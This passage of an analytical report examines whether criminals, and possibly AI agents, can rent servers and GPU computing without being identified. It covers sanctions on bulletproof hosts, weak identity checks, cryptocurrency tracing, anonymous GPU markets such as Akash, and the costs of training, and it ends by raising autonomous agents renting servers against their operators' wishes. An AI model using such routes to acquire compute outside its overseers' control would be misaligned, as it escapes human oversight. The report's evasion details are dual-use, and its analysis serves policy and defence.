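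Intel 471's tracking gives little support to this prediction. Yalishanda's fast-flux service kept running for another five months, and when it faltered, the only legal trouble known at the time was the Russian fraud case. The sanctions may have made it harder to pay suppliers or recruit customers, but nobody has published figures on either effect. The sanctions were also poorly suited to a service spread over so many hosting companies, because those companies could obey the ban only if they knew who was renting from them.

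### Sanctions on a VPN service

In July 2026 the US Treasury applied the same method to First VPN Service, a VPN company that had advertised on criminal forums since 2014. A VPN hides a user's location by sending their traffic through the company's servers. First VPN Service promised to keep no logs and not to cooperate with the police. According to *U.S. Treasury Sanctions VPN Provider and Cryptor Seller* (Paganini, 2026), the service's customers included ransomware gangs that had attacked hospitals, banks and local governments. The Treasury also sanctioned the service's administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, and a man who sold tools for disguising malware.

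French and Dutch authorities led an investigation of this service that began in December 2021. Police copied its user database and took down its 33 servers in 27 countries in May 2026. This happened before the sanctions, so the sanctions could only make it harder for the service to return.

Sanctions may not be very effective at cutting a provider off. The Treasury says that Rashevskyi used false names to rent servers from companies that might otherwise have refused because of earlier complaints. A ban on dealing with Rashevskyi will not stop a hosting company that thinks it is dealing with somebody else. The Treasury attributes billions of dollars of losses to ransomware groups that used the VPN service or the disguising tools, but this estimate covers damage before the sanctions and doesn't measure their effect.

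### Did the upstream provider make the difference?

The table counts days from each provider's first listing in these cases. A blank in the third column means that no replacement is publicly known, though one may exist.

| Provider | First listed | First known replacement | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | 11 February 2025 | – | 127 servers, seized the same week |
| Stark Industries | 20 May 2025 | 7 days before, or earlier if UFO Hosting counts | 11 of 35 VPN services within six months; over 800 servers seized after a year |
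| Aeza | 1 July 2025 | Same day | Hypercore's network, 100 days after its own listing |
| Media Land | 19 November 2025 | – | None measured in the first five months |
| First VPN Service | 13 July 2026 | – | 33 servers, taken down two months before |

The large, certain losses all came from police seizures. Action against an upstream provider is harder to judge because it rarely happened on its own. In the Stark case, FIOD arrested the upstream provider's operator and seized the servers on the same day. MIRhosting later suspended WorkTitans, which might have been enough to disconnect it, but the effect of the suspension can't be separated from that of the seizure.

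Aeza lost an upstream provider before the sanctions. The hosting company DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza in 2024, after Qurium described Aeza's links to a Russian disinformation campaign. Aeza turned to aurologic and kept operating. One company's refusal therefore doesn't cut a provider off if another company will accept it as a customer, as McColo's brief return in 2008 also showed.

A refusal would do more damage if the other large carriers joined it. Recorded Future found more than a dozen suspect hosting networks connected through aurologic. One of them, Global-Data System, routed all eleven of its address blocks through aurologic, and another, Railnet, routed about 95% of its nineteen. If aurologic had disconnected these networks without warning, their service would have been seriously disrupted, at least until they found another provider. Aeza would have been less affected because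 about half of its blocks used other routes.

The law gave aurologic less reason to cut off Aeza than it gave MIRhosting to cut off Stark. Stark was on the EU's list and MIRhosting was in the EU, so serving Stark could lead to arrest. Aeza was on the American and British lists but not the EU's. Aurologic risked American penalties if it served Aeza, but German police had no comparable EU ban to enforce. Two cases are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes. Still, an upstream provider is more likely to cut off a sanctioned host if the country where the provider operates adopts and enforces the same sanctions.

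Even then, an upstream provider has to recognise the host under its new name. In April 2025, somebody registered a network as metaspinner net GmbH, the name of a real software company in Hamburg, and connected it only through aurologic. Recorded Future attributes the network to people probably linked to Virtualine. The real company later presented a forged agreement that had been used for the registration, and checking the public company register would have exposed the forgery. By October the network had more than 76 malware control servers. Its address blocks then moved to a new organisation, Lanedo, whose name also came from a real Hamburg firm.

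## Can an ordinary server be rented without showing who you are?

Renting a single server often takes much less than the forged agreement behind the metaspinner network. Some hosts accept an email address and a cryptocurrency payment. Many others ask for a name and address but check little more than whether the card works, so criminals can open accounts with someone else's details. These customers may stay unidentified, but they can still lose the server after the first complaint.

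### Collecting a name and checking it

Large cloud companies collect a good deal of information about their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role these companies could play in regulating AI, lists details including names, billing addresses, card data, IP addresses, access times and device identifiers. But the companies may not have checked the name a customer typed into a form.

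Amazon's cloud business, AWS, collects roughly the same details everywhere but checks them differently by country. A new customer normally gives an email address, contact details and a payment method, then enters a code sent to a phone. AWS calls this step "identity verification", although it only shows that the customer can receive messages at that number. In India, where government rules require more, AWS also asks for a document such as a voter card or tax card, according to its *Manage accounts in India*. It checks that the document number is valid and that the name matches the account, and the customer can't use the service until both checks succeed.

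AWS sometimes asks customers elsewhere for documents too. In *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, a post on AWS's help forum, the foreign owner of an American company describes sending registration papers, a tax letter and a bank statement, which AWS rejected several times without saying what was wrong. One complaint can't show how common this is, but stricter checks will presumably keep out some honest customers.

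Other hosts let customers choose between showing a document and paying in advance. The German company Hetzner may ask for a copy of a government ID or accept a credit card prepayment instead, according to its *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024, updated in July 2026). netcup's *Identity Verification With Stripe* describes a stronger check, in which the payment company Stripe photographs both sides of the ID and compares it with three pictures of the customer's face. But in April 2026 netcup listed this check as unavailable, which left only prepayment.

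Prepayment by card protects a host against unpaid bills but does less to establish who the customer is. The host mainly learns that the bank will pay, not that the cardholder placed the order. Police can later get the cardholder's name from the bank, but if the card was stolen, that name is the victim's.

| What the customer supplies | What the host can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
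| Name and address on a form | Nothing without a further check | Whether the person exists |
| Code sent to an email address or phone | The customer can read messages there | Who the customer is |
| Card payment | A bank will pay | Whether the cardholder placed the order |
| Number of an official document | The document exists and the names match | Whether the customer is the person named |
| Document and photos of the customer's face | The customer looks like the person on the document | Whether the customer is acting for somebody else |

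Identity checks cost money and drive customers away, so many hosts save them for orders that look risky. xneelo, a South African host, gives each new account points for features linked to fraud and asks flagged customers for an ID and proof of address. Hetzner looks more closely at large or expensive first orders. A smaller host may only require customers to give accurate details. HOST-C requires a legal name and a home address in its *Service Suspension Rules, Malicious Activities & Other Policies* and threatens to suspend accounts with false details. It can act on that threat only if it discovers the false details, and it may have no reason to look until somebody complains about the server.

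### Hosts that ask for almost nothing

Some hosts advertise that they ask customers for little information. Cloudzy's *Anonymous VPS Hosting* offers servers to anyone who has a working email address and can pay, with cryptocurrency accepted. The company, based in Dubai, asks for no ID or phone number. A few hosts don't require an email address either. The review site HostAdvice describes one that identifies each customer by a single 32-character code.

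Resellers can also rent mainstream cloud servers to customers who haven't identified themselves to the cloud provider. BitLaunch, a British company, accepts only cryptocurrency and resells servers from three well-known American clouds alongside its own. BitLaunch's *Buy Bitcoin VPS* says the company asks for "just an email and password". Customers are still bound by the cloud provider's rules, so either company may act on a complaint. But police who start with the cloud provider will find BitLaunch's name on the account and have to ask BitLaunch what it knows about the customer.

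Another small host that takes cryptocurrency does not normally require a photo ID from its customers, but they must pass an identity check before they can resell its servers through its automated system. Checking resellers makes sense because many bulletproof hosts are resellers.

Estimates of how many customers misuse such services differ widely. In August 2023 the security company Halcyon said that roughly half of Cloudzy's business was malicious. Cloudzy's chief executive put the figure at 2%, according to *Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups, US researchers say*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Moe (2023), in *Official Statement from Cloudzy Regarding Reuters News Article Dated August 2, 2023*, called Halcyon's claim that the company knowingly served criminals false and unsubstantiated. BitLaunch, in an account of how it handles abuse, reports malicious activity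 on about 1% of its active servers a month and says the share of its own addresses used as command-and-control servers has fallen from 1.33% to 0.64% since 2021.

A company can count only the abuse it finds or hears about, so the low figures are probably underestimates. Halcyon's could be too high, because a security company is more likely to notice a server that attacks somebody than one that holds a person's private files. Both Cloudzy and BitLaunch say they suspend offending servers, which is the opposite of CyberBunker's promise.

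### Stolen accounts and other people's names

A host that asks for personal details may be given someone else's. *Cloud as an Attack Platform* (2020), a study of how attackers use rented cloud machines, warned that they needed only valid card details to open an account. Some hosts were already reporting in Spamhaus' *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012) that half of their new subscriptions were fraudulent, usually paid for with stolen cards or hijacked PayPal accounts. Some hosts had begun asking customers in countries with a lot of fraud for passports, and some criminals responded with stolen or forged documents.

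These reports came from hosts that were asking for help, so the figure of half was probably not typical. Schematical's *Bad Actors are scamming tokens off of AI compute providers* reports a newer figure from the payment company Stripe, which found that bad actors made one in six attempted sign-ups. Stripe also said it had blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups in a month. Its one-in-six figure is hard to compare with the earlier one because Stripe was describing businesses that charge for AI by the token (a small piece of text), and it counted attempts, including those it blocked.

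In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that one group had created more than 130,000 accounts on cloud platforms. Several of the accounts had unpaid balances, which suggested that the group had used stolen or fake cards.

In another case, an American named Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that he allegedly opened the accounts under numerous fake identities. A court sentenced him in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York.

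Criminals can also buy access to a server that someone has already hacked. The hosting company then has the victim's name on record, and the buyer never deals with the company. Kropotov and colleagues found such servers on sale from $3 with no promise that they would last, and from $6 with a 12-hour guarantee. These low prices are misleading for anyone who needs a server to stay up, because replacing a $6 server every 12 hours would cost $360 over 30 days, about ten times what MaxiDed's customers typically paid for a VPS that allowed abuse. Many hacked servers surely last longer than the guarantee, so $360 is closer to a maximum.

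### What cryptocurrency hides

Paying with cryptocurrency can keep a customer's name from the host, but the payment itself is usually public. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record payments on a blockchain, a ledger where anyone can look up a payment's amount, its time, and the sending and receiving addresses. An address is a string of characters with no name attached, and one person can have thousands.

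Investigators try to group addresses that belong to the same person, a method called clustering. Suppose a customer pays $35 in bitcoin for a VPS, with $20 from one address and $15 from another. Nobody can spend from an address without its secret key, so the same person probably controls both. If investigators can put a name to either address, they have a likely name for the other. The method can go wrong because some services combine several people's payments into one transaction.

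Police often get the name of a server's renter from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many exchanges have to check their customers' identities. Police can first ask the host how the server was paid for. Cloudzy, for example, creates a new receiving address for each invoice, so it can match a payment to a particular order. Police can then trace the payment back through the ledger to an exchange and ask who withdrew the money.

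Any of these steps can fail. The host may have no record left, or the exchange may be in a country that won't cooperate. The customer may also have changed one cryptocurrency into another. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) notes the recent spread of services that let people swap tokens without handing them to an intermediary. Such a service may have no customer records for the police to request.

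Tracing also depends on knowing which addresses belong to which company. Blockchain-analysis firms sell this information, but outsiders can rarely check it because the companies keep their address lists private. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested the address labels sold by Chainalysis, the market leader, against records from three criminal services that police had seized. One of these was Wall Street Market, CyberBunker's best-known customer.

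Labels can also go out of date quickly. ICIJ's *Europe sanctioned crypto exchange HTX* reports that the tracing firm Global Ledger knew of 32 central wallets at HTX before Britain sanctioned the exchange. Two months later, the firm had found more than 750 on the Tron blockchain alone.

A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze the tokens at a particular address so that nobody can spend them. A freeze doesn't identify the owner or undo earlier payments, so it threatens a host that lets its income build up in one wallet more than a customer who holds only enough for next month's rent. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, although an exchange can still block a customer's account.

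Privacy coins such as Monero hide the amounts and addresses that Bitcoin makes public. Investigators can't simply trace a payment on the ledger, so they rely more on records held by the parties at either end. The exchange that sold the coins may know who bought them and when, and the host knows which order the payment covered. Linking these records is much harder than following a bitcoin payment, especially if the customer waited before spending the coins.

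Small bitcoin payments can also stay off the public ledger if they go through the Lightning network. Two users lock some bitcoin into a shared channel, which normally creates an entry in the ledger. They can then pay each other many times by updating how much of it belongs to each of them, and only the final balance goes into the ledger when they close the channel. Users who don't share a channel can pay each other through a chain of other people's channels, and the intermediaries usually see only their neighbours in the chain. A few dollars of rent may therefore never appear in public as a separate payment. Large sums are harder to send because each channel can carry only as much as its users have locked into it. The host still has a record of being paid, and a company that runs the customer's wallet may have one too.

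### The Aeza wallet

When the United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, the official listing, OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA*, included one of the host's cryptocurrency addresses, on Tron. In *OFAC Sanctions Aeza Group for Hosting Global Bulletproof Service which Enabled Cybercriminals* (2025), the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis reported that the wallet had received more than $350,000 and passed money on to accounts at various exchanges. *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025), by TRM Labs, another blockchain-analysis firm, gives the same total. It also reports regular withdrawals through exchanges and payment companies, and links to Garantex, a Russian exchange already under US sanctions.

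Most of Aeza's customers paid through a payment processor, which collected the money and passed it on, so the ledger did not directly connect their payments with Aeza's wallet. Chainalysis concluded that the wallet mainly handled these transfers and only occasionally received payments straight from customers.

The firm did find one likely customer, a seller of password-stealing software who had made regular payments directly to an address that Aeza used at an exchange. The amounts repeatedly matched the prices of some of Aeza's services, which is good evidence that someone was paying rent. The payments don't show who the seller was or which servers the money paid for. The exchange might be able to name the person who held Aeza's account, but the US authorities had already identified Aeza's leaders.

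Nominis (2025) wrote that the wallet "held" $350,000, but the other two firms said it had received that much over time. Because Aeza kept moving money to exchanges, the balance on the day of the sanctions may have been far smaller. The $350,000 also does not measure Aeza's income, because the host may have had other wallets and other ways of being paid.

Nominis added that the wallet remained in use after the sanctions, though it posted this only a day later, too soon to show much about their long-term effect. Listing an address doesn't freeze it. People who aren't bound by the sanctions can still send money there, and Aeza can move the funds unless a stablecoin issuer freezes them. Aeza could also open a new wallet.

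### Evidence after the purchase

An anonymous payment protects the customer only at the moment of sale. The customer still has to connect to the server, and the host can see the IP address the connection comes from. BitLaunch's *The best private VPS* warns that many providers keep such information to deal with abuse, and that it could indirectly lead to a customer's legal identity. A VPN would show the host a different address, but the VPN company may know the real one, and police may obtain its records, as they did with First VPN Service.

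A server's traffic can also connect accounts that seem unrelated. In the cases Spamhaus described, criminals signed up again under a new stolen identity each time a host threw them out, but their new servers often communicated with the same back-end machine as the old ones. A host that watched for connections to that machine could recognise the customer without learning a name.

The disk may hold more personal evidence, such as messages, passwords or the addresses of other servers. Encryption protects a disk while the machine is off, but a running server keeps the key in memory, where whoever controls the physical machine may be able to copy it. One host that sells anonymous servers warns customers that a no-logs promise covers only the host's systems. The customer's operating system and programs still produce their own logs.

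This evidence is useful only if somebody looks for it. Some of the hosts in *Behind the Curtain* relied mainly on customers to report problems, so an anonymous server may run for years if nobody complains about it.

### Once somebody complains

A complaint can quickly end an anonymous rental. BitLaunch says it usually takes a reported server offline before investigating. In severe cases it destroys the server and bans the account with no right of appeal. Anonymous customers are badly placed to argue, because they may be unable to prove that an account is theirs and are unlikely to go to court over a few dollars of rent if that would mean giving their name.

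CyberBunker sold its customers anonymity and a promise to keep them online, while an ordinary host that doesn't check identities offers only anonymity. A bulletproof host could also know who a customer is and still protect them. Anonymity may be enough for a short job, but a criminal who needs the same server for months also has to find a host that will ignore complaints, or be ready to move to another server.

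A customer who only needs another small server can move easily. Cloudzy says a new VPS is ready in 60 seconds. BitLaunch allows one account per person, but it can't reliably enforce the rule without checking identities. Moving is harder for a customer whose data or hacked computers depended on the old server.

CISA and its partners hope that pressure on bulletproof hosts will force criminals to use companies that respond to complaints. Criminals who switched would have to rebuild their servers more often, though the switch wouldn't identify them to the police.

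## How much AI computing can an unidentified renter get?

A VPS that costs $35 a month can host a phishing page or a control server, but a large AI model needs specialised chips that cost a few dollars an hour each. On some markets, anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet can rent these chips without giving a name. A renter who found an available machine with eight Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, could run a capable AI model on it for about $15,700 a month at November 2026 prices. Training one of the largest models from scratch takes thousands of times as much computing, and these markets have far too few chips for it.

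### How Akash rents out a chip

Akash is a marketplace where independent owners rent out computers, including machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. It is one of the best documented permissionless GPU markets.

To rent one H100 on Akash, a renter writes a short file that names a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run), the hardware it requires and the most they will pay. They submit the request to Akash's blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the request stays open for about five minutes. Machine owners run software that watches for requests and bids automatically, usually within two minutes. In this reverse auction, owners compete by offering lower prices, but the renter can accept a higher bid from an owner they trust more.

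When the renter accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease that fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The renter then sends detailed instructions straight to the owner, whose machine downloads the container and normally starts it within a minute. The blockchain pays the owner from the renter's deposit about every six seconds, a little under half a cent each time at $2.73 an hour. The program stops if the deposit runs out, and a renter who closes the lease before then gets the rest back.

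The deposit is in ACT, a non-transferable credit worth about a dollar. A renter can buy ACT by card on Akash's website or get it by destroying some of Akash's cryptocurrency, AKT. The second route doesn't require a name, though an exchange that sold the AKT may know the buyer's identity.

### Who can refuse or stop a renter

Akash's blockchain publicly shows the renter's wallet address, the hardware, the price and the machine owner who won the lease. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* says the renter's instructions are public on the blockchain too, but the technical documentation says the full instructions go only to the machine's owner. If the technical documentation is right, an investigator can see from the blockchain that a wallet rented an H100 for a week, but not what the renter used it for.

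The software that runs the blockchain checks the deposit and the bids, and nobody has to approve the renter. People who hold AKT could in principle vote to change the software to shut out a particular wallet, but a short job would be over before the change took effect. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports that the vote on a major upgrade in March 2026 took a week, and that the upgrade took effect ten days later.

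The operator of Akash's website, Console, has more control. It manages customers' wallets and takes card payments, so it can turn a customer away or close an account. But Akash also offers a version called Console Air for renters who want to hold their own keys and run the website themselves. A refusal by Console's operator doesn't affect these renters.

Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, has *Terms of Service* (2026) for people who rent out gaming cards from home through a programme called Homenode. These suppliers must give a name, an email address and a wallet address, and declare that they are not on the US sanctions list and have no ties to sanctioned places such as Iran or North Korea. The declaration by itself stops only people who answer honestly. Akash still requires more from these suppliers than from renters who use their own wallets.

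An American machine owner may therefore break US sanctions law without knowing it, even though software matched the owner with the renter. The owner could check the renter's wallet address against the official sanctions list, but that would catch only wallets the authorities already know about.

The machine's owner has the most power to refuse or remove a renter. Owners can limit their bids to a list of approved wallets, according to Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024), but they must set up the list by hand, and it applies to all their machines. An owner who bids on everyone's requests learns which container the renter wants to run only after the lease is created. The owner can then close the lease, and can also block particular containers. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposed a shared database of programs that owners might want to refuse. Akash still lists the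 proposal as a draft, with completion planned for the end of 2026.

Normally a machine's owner can close a lease without warning. Under a rule that Akash finalised in June 2026, the owner and renter can instead agree on a notice period of between one hour and 30 days. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* explains that the owner can't close the lease on the blockchain until the notice period ends, and that the renter keeps paying the full rate during it. The rule was meant for repairs and removals, but a renter could also ask for 30 days' notice to guard against being shut down over complaints. This would give little protection, because the owner can still unplug the machine while the lease is open.

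A renter who loses a machine has to reopen the bidding to find another owner. Since March 2026 the blockchain can record why a lease ended, which might help other owners avoid a wallet with a bad history. But a renter can easily replace a wallet, so owners learn little from the record about the person behind it.

The data centre can also cut off a machine it houses, as it can any other server. A Homenode machine is in somebody's house, so only the householder or their internet provider could cut it off. Akash promotes its network with the slogan "No Off Switch". Nobody can shut down the whole network, but each machine on it can be shut down individually.

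### Companies behind the other networks

Two other GPU markets depend more heavily on ordinary companies. One is io.net, which combines its own supply with chips from other networks such as Render and Aethir. In April 2025, io.net passed SOC 2, an audit of how an organisation protects its customers' data, according to Carpinito's *Decentralized Compute Networks*, a report that io.net paid for. An organisation that can pass such an audit can presumably close a customer's account. Even if io.net accepts a renter, the network that supplies the chips might not.

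GPU.net is another marketplace that presents itself as decentralised. Nanos, Nishball and Patel rented two machines there for *GPU.net*, their review for the research company SemiAnalysis. One machine was in NexGen Cloud's Montreal data centre and the other was in Sharon AI's Melbourne data centre. Both companies are conventional cloud providers, which can set their own rules and disconnect a machine. GPU.net's customers are therefore in much the same position as BitLaunch's, who rent mainstream cloud servers through a reseller.

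Akash is closer to a permissionless market for small orders, but it handles large ones more like an ordinary company. Its newest chips have no public price, and customers have to request access to them. A customer who wants a cluster of linked machines has to fill in a form and wait for a quote. A person can then ask who the customer is, so an unidentified renter may be limited to the single machines that owners offer automatically.

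### How many chips are really there?

These networks often advertise far more chips than a renter can get. The table compares the advertised totals with the best available counts and tests.

| Network | Advertised or registered | Counted or tested |
|---|---|---|
| io.net | 327,000 devices | About 2,000 to 7,000 active on a typical day |
| GPU.net | 121,000 GPUs | Testers rented three, after bookings for the best H100s failed |
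| Akash | More than 1,000 GPUs in 2025 | 249 GPUs in June 2026, of which 119 were in use |

The io.net figures come from *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The total of 327,000 includes devices that have since left the network and fake ones that attackers registered in 2024. Only about 1% to 2% of the total is active on a given day, depending on the counting method. Wu points out that no independent body monitors the gap between claimed and actual capacity on such networks.

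At GPU.net, Nanos and colleagues tried to book SXM versions of the H100 and the newer H200, which sit in servers with very fast links between the chips. Every attempt ended in a booking error. They eventually got a single H100 that plugs in like an ordinary graphics card, and a machine with two less powerful chips. Each was ready in about two minutes, but one arrived without the software needed to use its GPU. The H100 cost $2.15 an hour.

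The same testers had less luck with Akash. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Akash Network*, found no H100 or H200 available. They then asked for an RTX 4090, a gaming card that Akash appeared to have, and gave up after a few hours without receiving a bid. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". The review is undated and describes one attempt, so availability may have improved since. It still suggests that a chip counted in a network's statistics may not be available to rent when somebody wants it.

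Akash Network's own figures also need to be read with care. It reported more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025, with 60% in use on average. TokenPost, summarising figures from the research company Messari, gives an average of only 334 GPUs for the first quarter of 2026, of which 84 (25%) were in use. That total was less than half the previous quarter's. The article puts utilisation at 33.7%, apparently because somebody divided the GPUs in use by the idle ones instead of by the total. The quarterly changes in the article imply that about 25% were also in use at the end of 2025. Akash's 1,000 may count every GPU that joined during the year, but the 60% is harder to explain.

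The June figures in the table come from Akash's public capacity data, as quoted in *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a post on an investment blog. They show 130 idle GPUs, but these include gaming cards and older chips as well as H100s. An unidentified renter can only use what other customers have left, and that can shrink quickly when demand rises. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that companies had sold out of on-demand GPUs. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35.

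As of 25 November 2026, renting an H100 on Akash cost an average of $2.73 an hour, according to Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*. Akash's homepage advertises H100s at $1.33, less than half as much. The higher figure is the better guide because it averages recent bids, weighted by how many chips each owner offers. But it doesn't show that any owner had eight H100s free in one machine.

### Eight H100s for a month

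A renter who found such a machine would use 5,760 GPU-hours in 30 days (8 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days). Renting the GPUs would cost about $12,400 at GPU.net's price of $2.15 an hour. At Akash's November price, it would cost about $15,700, or roughly 450 times as much as MaxiDed's typical VPS for abuse. Ordinary memory and storage would cost extra.

Whether an AI model fits on the machine depends mainly on how many parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) it has. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so eight have 640 GB. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can shrink a model by using eight or four bits instead, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows how much memory the weights alone would need.

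| Size of model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters (INTELLECT-2) | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 72 billion (Covenant-72B) | 144 GB | 72 GB | 36 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B would fit easily in the machine's 640 GB of memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that anyone can download, is slightly too large at eight bits per parameter but fits at four. A newer model with a trillion parameters would also fit at four bits, with 140 GB left over. The machine needs some of that spare memory for the text the model is processing.

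Smaller models need much less. At four bits, a model the size of Covenant-72B would fit on two RTX 4090s, which have 24 GB each, although it would run more slowly. Renting the pair for 30 days would cost about $520 at Akash's November price of $0.36 an hour per card. Cost is not much of an obstacle to running a mid-sized model anonymously. Finding an available machine may be harder, as the testers' wait for a single RTX 4090 suggests.

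### Training with 10²⁶ operations

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. If each H100 completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. That would cost $149 million at $2.15 an hour, or $190 million at $2.73. The eight-chip machine, running for 30 days, would complete about one part in 12,000 of the work.

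The renter would also struggle to find enough GPUs. The training run would take 16 years on 500 H100s, which is about twice the number of GPUs of all kinds that Akash had in June. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. About 7,000 devices are active on io.net on a busy day. Even if they were all H100s, the run would take more than a year, and many are surely slower than that. According to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026), customers' total spending on Akash since its launch passed $5 million in early 2026. The training run would cost 38 times as much.

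The calculation favours the renter. It assumes that the chips never stop and that they reach about 40% of their theoretical top speed, which is realistic in a well-run data centre but not on machines scattered around the world. It leaves out failed attempts and the experiments that usually come before a large run. It also assumes that prices would stay the same while one customer rented every available H100.

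A run of 10²⁴ operations is much more practical because it needs a hundredth of the computing. It would cost about $1.9 million and take 58 days on 500 H100s. A well-funded renter could afford that, but would still have to find the 500 chips and get them to work together.

### Training over slow links

Training usually splits the text among many chips, which process it at the same time. After each step, the chips combine their results into one update, and none can start the next step until it has that update. Chips in the same server exchange results over links hundreds of times faster than an ordinary network connection.

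Suppose several sites each hold a copy of a model with 72 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a full update is 144 GB, which takes almost two and a half minutes to send at one gigabyte per second. If the sites send a full update at each of 100,000 steps, the chips will be idle for a total of 167 days. Carpinito estimates that connections of this speed can make training two to three times slower. With that slowdown, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take 32 to 48 years on 500 chips and cost $380 million to $570 million. io.net, which paid for Carpinito's report, had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

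Researchers have found ways to send less data. Nous Research, an AI company, compresses the updates with a method similar to the one that makes JPEG image files small. In 2025 it announced plans to train a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience this way. Another company, Prime Intellect, released INTELLECT-2 the same year after training it on machines around the world using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the successful attempts. This suits scattered machines because most of the computing goes into the attempts, which each machine can make by itself. Other machines update the model in the meantime, so no machine has to wait for the slowest one.

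Covenant-72B was a harder test because its makers trained it from scratch. More than 70 independent operators trained it together in early 2026. On standard benchmarks, it matched open-weight models already in commercial use. In May 2026, Wu called its training the largest decentralised run of this kind. The model has about a ninth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1.

Covenant-72B shows that scattered machines can train a useful model, but it doesn't show that an unidentified renter could pay for one. The machines' operators chose to join a shared project. Wu discusses it as part of Bittensor, a network that rewards operators with its own cryptocurrency. On Bittensor's leading sub-network, these rewards are worth 20 to 40 times what customers pay. A renter on Akash gets no such subsidy. Somebody could perhaps start a shared project under a false name, but they would have to persuade dozens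 of operators to join, and the operators could leave if they disliked the project's direction.

### When machines drop out

A renter doing a large run would also have to cope with losing some of the machines. Five hundred H100s would fill about 63 eight-chip machines. Nobody has published how often Akash's owners end leases early, but hosting companies ended 16% of MaxiDed's ordinary leases early, and those leases typically lasted about three months. At that rate, the renter would lose about ten of the 63 machines in three months, or one every nine days. MaxiDed was a different kind of market, so the rate on Akash could be much higher or lower.

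Losing a machine can stop the whole run if the remaining chips need its update to continue. Developers therefore save copies of the model at regular intervals and restart from the latest one. The renter would have to store these copies elsewhere, find a replacement machine and load the model onto it. A long notice period would make this easier, but only owners who accept it can bid, so the renter would have fewer machines to choose from.

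Running a finished model is less vulnerable to interruption. The renter needs only one machine at a time, and can download a public model again if the owner ends the lease. A renter with a second machine already running may hardly notice.

### What the owner can read and copy

A renter who hides their identity from the market also has to trust the machine's owner, a stranger, with their program. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* acknowledges that in a standard Akash lease, the owner's operating system has full access to the memory the program uses. The owner could read the questions put to an AI model and its answers, copy any passwords or wallet keys in memory, or take the model itself. Losing the model hardly matters if anyone can download it, but it would matter a great deal to someone running a stolen or secretly trained one.

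Akash introduced a partial remedy, confidential computing, in July 2026. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the owner's operating system can't read it. The renter asks for this protection in the original request, and only owners with suitable hardware can bid. On machines with the right Nvidia chips, it also covers data on the GPU. Akash says encrypting memory slows the machine by about 1% to 5%.

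The renter also needs proof that the protection is real, since a dishonest owner could falsely claim to have it. In a procedure called attestation, the renter sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns a signed report that contains it. The renter then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.

Osuri's *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* announced Akash's confidential computing feature with an example that ran a small model but skipped attestation. Akash's documentation now explains how to request an attestation report, but still marks the feature as experimental. Osuri also warned that few owners had the required hardware yet and that renters might get no bids.

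The protection is incomplete on the eight-chip machine because Nvidia's H100s don't encrypt the fast links between them. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 has to be split across several H100s, so parts of its work would cross those links unprotected. According to Osuri, Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, fixes this, but Akash offers Blackwell's data-centre chips only on request.

The owner also has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory, recorded the data passing between them, and extracted secret keys that protect confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors. They also obtained attestation keys, which an attacker could use to run AI programs without Nvidia's protection. Few owners would go to this much trouble over an unknown customer's chatbot. A valuable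 stolen model might be worth the effort, and its holder could not know which owners were able to carry out the attack.

Confidential computing would also make it harder for a cooperative owner to help the police. An owner who receives a complaint could still see the container's name, how many chips it uses and how much data it sends, but might be unable to check what the program is doing. The owner would then have to decide from that evidence alone whether to close the lease.

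## Can an AI agent rent a server by itself?

An AI agent can rent a small server by itself if somebody gives it cryptocurrency and it buys from a host that doesn't ask for a name. A developer at the wallet company Alby says his agent did this in early 2026. A program with no AI model can follow the same steps. Keeping the server is harder, because the agent has to get the money for next month's rent and usually depends on an AI model that somebody else runs. There is no publicly known, confirmed case of an agent renting servers against its operator's wishes.

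### From an empty wallet to a running server

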